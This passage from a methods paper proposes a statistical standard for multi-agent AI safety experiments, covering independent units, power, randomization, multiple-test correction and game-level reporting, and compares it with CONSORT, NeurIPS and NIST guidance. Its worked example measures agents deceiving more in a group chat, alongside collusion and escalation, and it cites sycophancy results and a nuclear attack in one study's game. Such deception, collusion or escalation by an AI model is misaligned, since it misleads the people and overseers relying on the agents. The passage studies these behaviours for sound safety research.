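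The 99% confidence intervals for the simulated and real months overlapped for the numbers of users and new posts. The simulations had more comments and higher average toxicity. Noisier data make overlap more likely, as with the reference band in the sepsis experiment, so an equivalence test would have been better. The 30 real months also come from one forum, so neighboring months may be correlated, while the simulations were run separately.

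Gringras tested how safety scores change when software splits a task between several calls to a model. The main study has 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks. A multi-agent setup changed the average score by less than the preregistered margin of 2 points. Map-reduce, a setup that divides a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). That is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

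The study also shows how to change a plan openly. Gringras discovered that one set of registered questions, meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not measure a safety property. Gringras introduced a replacement in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions as a control. The paper labels a later experiment as exploratory because Gringras designed it after seeing the main results. Gringras also repeated the main analysis under 18 combinations of choices about models, benchmarks and unreadable answers.

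Here too, the averages obscure opposite effects in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The sample size is also not a suitable target for multi-agent games, because complete games are much harder to collect than answers to separate benchmark questions.

### A recommended standard

This standard is for experiments that researchers present as evidence for or against a safety claim.

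1. Name the claim and its independent unit, because the same data may contain 80 games but only one scenario or one model.
2. Fix the primary outcomes and the families of tests before collecting data, because researchers who choose afterwards tend to choose whatever came out significant.
3. Simulate power with the planned test and the variation seen in a pilot, because an experiment that would probably miss a serious effect cannot provide reassurance.
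4. Assign games to arms at random, run the arms over the same period, and pair games by scenario or saved state, because this keeps model updates and difficult scenarios from looking like effects of the treatment.
5. Analyze the results by game, or by a larger unit if the claim requires it, because agents in the same game influence each other.
6. Use a permutation test, a t-test on game averages or a correction for few clusters, because the usual standard errors are too small with few games.
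7. Correct for multiple tests within each family, because the most striking of many results is often due to chance.
8. Report the number of games in every cell, estimates with intervals, the intraclass correlation and all tests run, because readers need these to judge the result and plan the next experiment.
9. Release a table with one row per game, because other researchers can then check the analysis or repeat it with a different unit.

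The table of games should list every game, including those that failed or that the researchers excluded, with its arm, scenario, model version, date and outcomes. Researchers can publish this table even when the transcripts contain dangerous information.

If researchers publish this table, others can later fix a poor choice of unit of analysis, statistical test or multiple-comparisons correction. Nobody can add randomization or an advance plan after the experiment, so these deserve the most attention at the start.

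When the analysis already uses game averages, the intraclass correlation is mainly useful for planning, because it shows whether the next experiment would gain more from extra agents or extra games. In the running example it is 0.24, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.46 (own calculation). If many studies reported it, researchers could combine the estimates.

### Lighter requirements for exploration and single incidents

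The full standard would be excessive for a study that only looks for behavior worth investigating. Ye and colleagues propose matching the strictness of the checks to the claim. They distinguish exploratory studies from studies that claim to explain why something happens, and reserve the strictest checks for claims about policies or interventions. They say even an exploratory study should show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

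Researchers running an exploratory study can therefore omit the power calculation, the preregistration and the correction for multiple tests. They should still count games correctly, report every outcome they examined, and release the game-level table. They should present the results as estimates with intervals, not as confirmed effects. If a finding seems important, they can test it on new games under the full standard.

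Researchers should publish a single alarming incident, such as the deliberate nuclear attack in one of Payne's games, promptly and without a significance test, but with these details:

- the transcript, or a description if the transcript is dangerous, and the exact settings
- whether the agent chose the action or the environment caused it
- how many games they ran in total, and how they searched them
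- what happened when they repeated the game from the start and from a state saved just before the incident

Readers need the total number of games to judge whether an incident is rare or common. One incident in 50 games is a rate of 2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 11% (own calculation). This interval is valid only if the researchers defined the incident before they looked at the games. If they searched the 50 games for anything alarming, they need new games to estimate how often the behavior they found occurs.

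### The running example from plan to report

Suppose the 20 games in the running example were a pilot. The group chat seemed to raise deception by 20 points, but the interval included zero and all the games used one scenario. The researchers now plan a larger experiment.

The researchers claim that a group chat makes agents running on this model more deceptive in scenarios of this kind, so the independent unit is the scenario. They will test the primary outcome, the share of agents that deceive in a game, once at the 5% level. Collusion, escalation and missed safety checks form a second family of three tests. The researchers decide that a rise of 20 percentage points would be enough to stop them from using group chats.

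The researchers plan to play each scenario once with the chat and once without it. In the pilot, the standard deviation between games was 29 points. The pilot could not measure how much the chat's effect varies between scenarios, so the researchers assume a standard deviation of 15 points for it. The difference between paired games then has a standard deviation of √(15² + 2 × 29²), or about 44 points. With 40 scenarios, the power to detect a rise of 20 points is about 81%. If the standard deviation of the effect is 25 points instead of 15, the power is 73% (own calculations). Before publishing the plan, the researchers check the calculation with a simulation that draws whole numbers of deceiving agents.

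They write 40 scenarios and run the two games of each pair one after the other, tossing a coin to decide which comes first. Every game starts with eight fresh copies of the model. They exclude the pilot games from the analysis because the high result in those games prompted the experiment, and including them would bias the estimate upward.

Suppose 128 of 320 agents deceive without the chat (40%) and 184 of 320 deceive with it (57.5%). The researchers calculate the difference in deception rates for each of the 40 scenarios. These differences average 17.5 points with a standard deviation of 42, which gives a standard error of 6.6 and a 95% interval from 4 to 31 points. A permutation test that flips the signs of the differences gives a p-value of about 0.01 (own calculations). The secondary outcomes have p-values of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.64, which Holm's method adjusts to 0.06, 0.40 and 0.64.

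The researchers could report the result like this:

> Eight copies of one model played each of 40 scenarios twice, once with a group chat and once without, for a total of 80 games. The chat raised the share of agents who deceived from 40% to 57.5%, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 31, p = 0.01). The unit of analysis was the scenario, and the intraclass correlation within games was 0.28. None of the three secondary outcomes changed significantly after Holm correction (adjusted p = 0.06, 0.40 and 0.64).

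Treating the 640 agents as independent would have given the same difference of 17.5 points, but with an interval of 10 to 25 points and a p-value of 0.000007 (own calculation). Readers would have thought the size of the effect was much better established than it is.

### How existing guidance compares

Medicine has the closest equivalent to this standard in CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for randomized trials first published in 1996. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues updated its extension for cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to a treatment. Under the extension, a sample size calculation should include the number or size of the clusters and the intraclass correlation.

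Guidelines alone do not ensure good reporting. *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 166 trials and found that only 34% reported every key element of the sample size calculation. About half gave an intraclass correlation, and 12% gave both the assumed and observed values. This is another reason to release game-level data, which lets readers calculate the correlation themselves.

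The closest medical design to paired games is the cluster crossover trial, in which each cluster receives both treatments in turn. *The quality of reporting in cluster randomised crossover trials* proposes that researchers report how their analysis accounted for clustering and who generated the random order. Both items apply unchanged to multi-agent experiments.

In machine learning, the NeurIPS paper checklist asks authors whether they report error bars and which sources of variation these cover. This is useful, but authors could answer yes even if their error bars treat every agent as independent. Adding a question about the independent unit would close this gap.

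The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant documents in early 2026. One of them, the draft guidelines *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft identifies randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions as two sources of variation. Both have equivalents in a multi-agent experiment if researchers treat a scenario as a question and a complete game as an answer, but not if they treat each agent's action as a separate answer.

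The Princeton researchers want NIST to require several runs of each task because an agent can succeed once by luck. Their own study used five runs per task. Five runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they are usually too few to compare two experimental arms.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its general accuracy on similar questions. This is the distinction between fixed and random scenarios. In tests of 22 models, the intervals for general accuracy were wider, so two models could differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general accuracy. NIST describes mixed-effects models as a promising way to estimate general accuracy more precisely, but they require additional assumptions, which evaluators should disclose.

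*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends power analysis but does not cover tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. Multi-agent safety experiments usually involve all three. According to the document, many of its practices also suit tests of agents, but these tests raise additional problems.

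### The objection of cost

Researchers may be unable to run this many games when a single pricing game takes two or three days, or when the newest models are expensive to run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources and advises them to weigh statistical power against their budget.

Most of the standard, however, requires no additional games. Only the power calculation and the correction for multiple tests can increase the number needed, and researchers can offset this by testing fewer conditions. The pricing study mentioned earlier divided 100 games among ten conditions. With ten games per condition, a comparison can reliably detect a difference of 1.3 standard deviations or more. If the same 100 games were split between two conditions, that threshold would fall to about 0.6 (own calculation).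 Eight conditions would then go untested, so the researchers would have to decide which comparison matters most.

Researchers can also reduce the computation each repetition needs. In the study of shared resources, ordinary code played the early rounds, and the models made only the final decision. A condition with 24 groups of nine agents therefore took 216 model decisions, but the results apply only to situations like the ones the code created. Researchers can also use smaller models. Ferrel ran 100 simulations with 100 agents each on a small open-weight model, using a rented server with one graphics processor. But a result from a small model may not hold for the models that developers deploy.

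If the budget still covers only a few games of the kind that matters, researchers can follow the requirements for exploratory studies and publish the estimate with its wide interval. Other teams can then add games to the released table if they use the same model version and settings and treat each team's games as a separate block.
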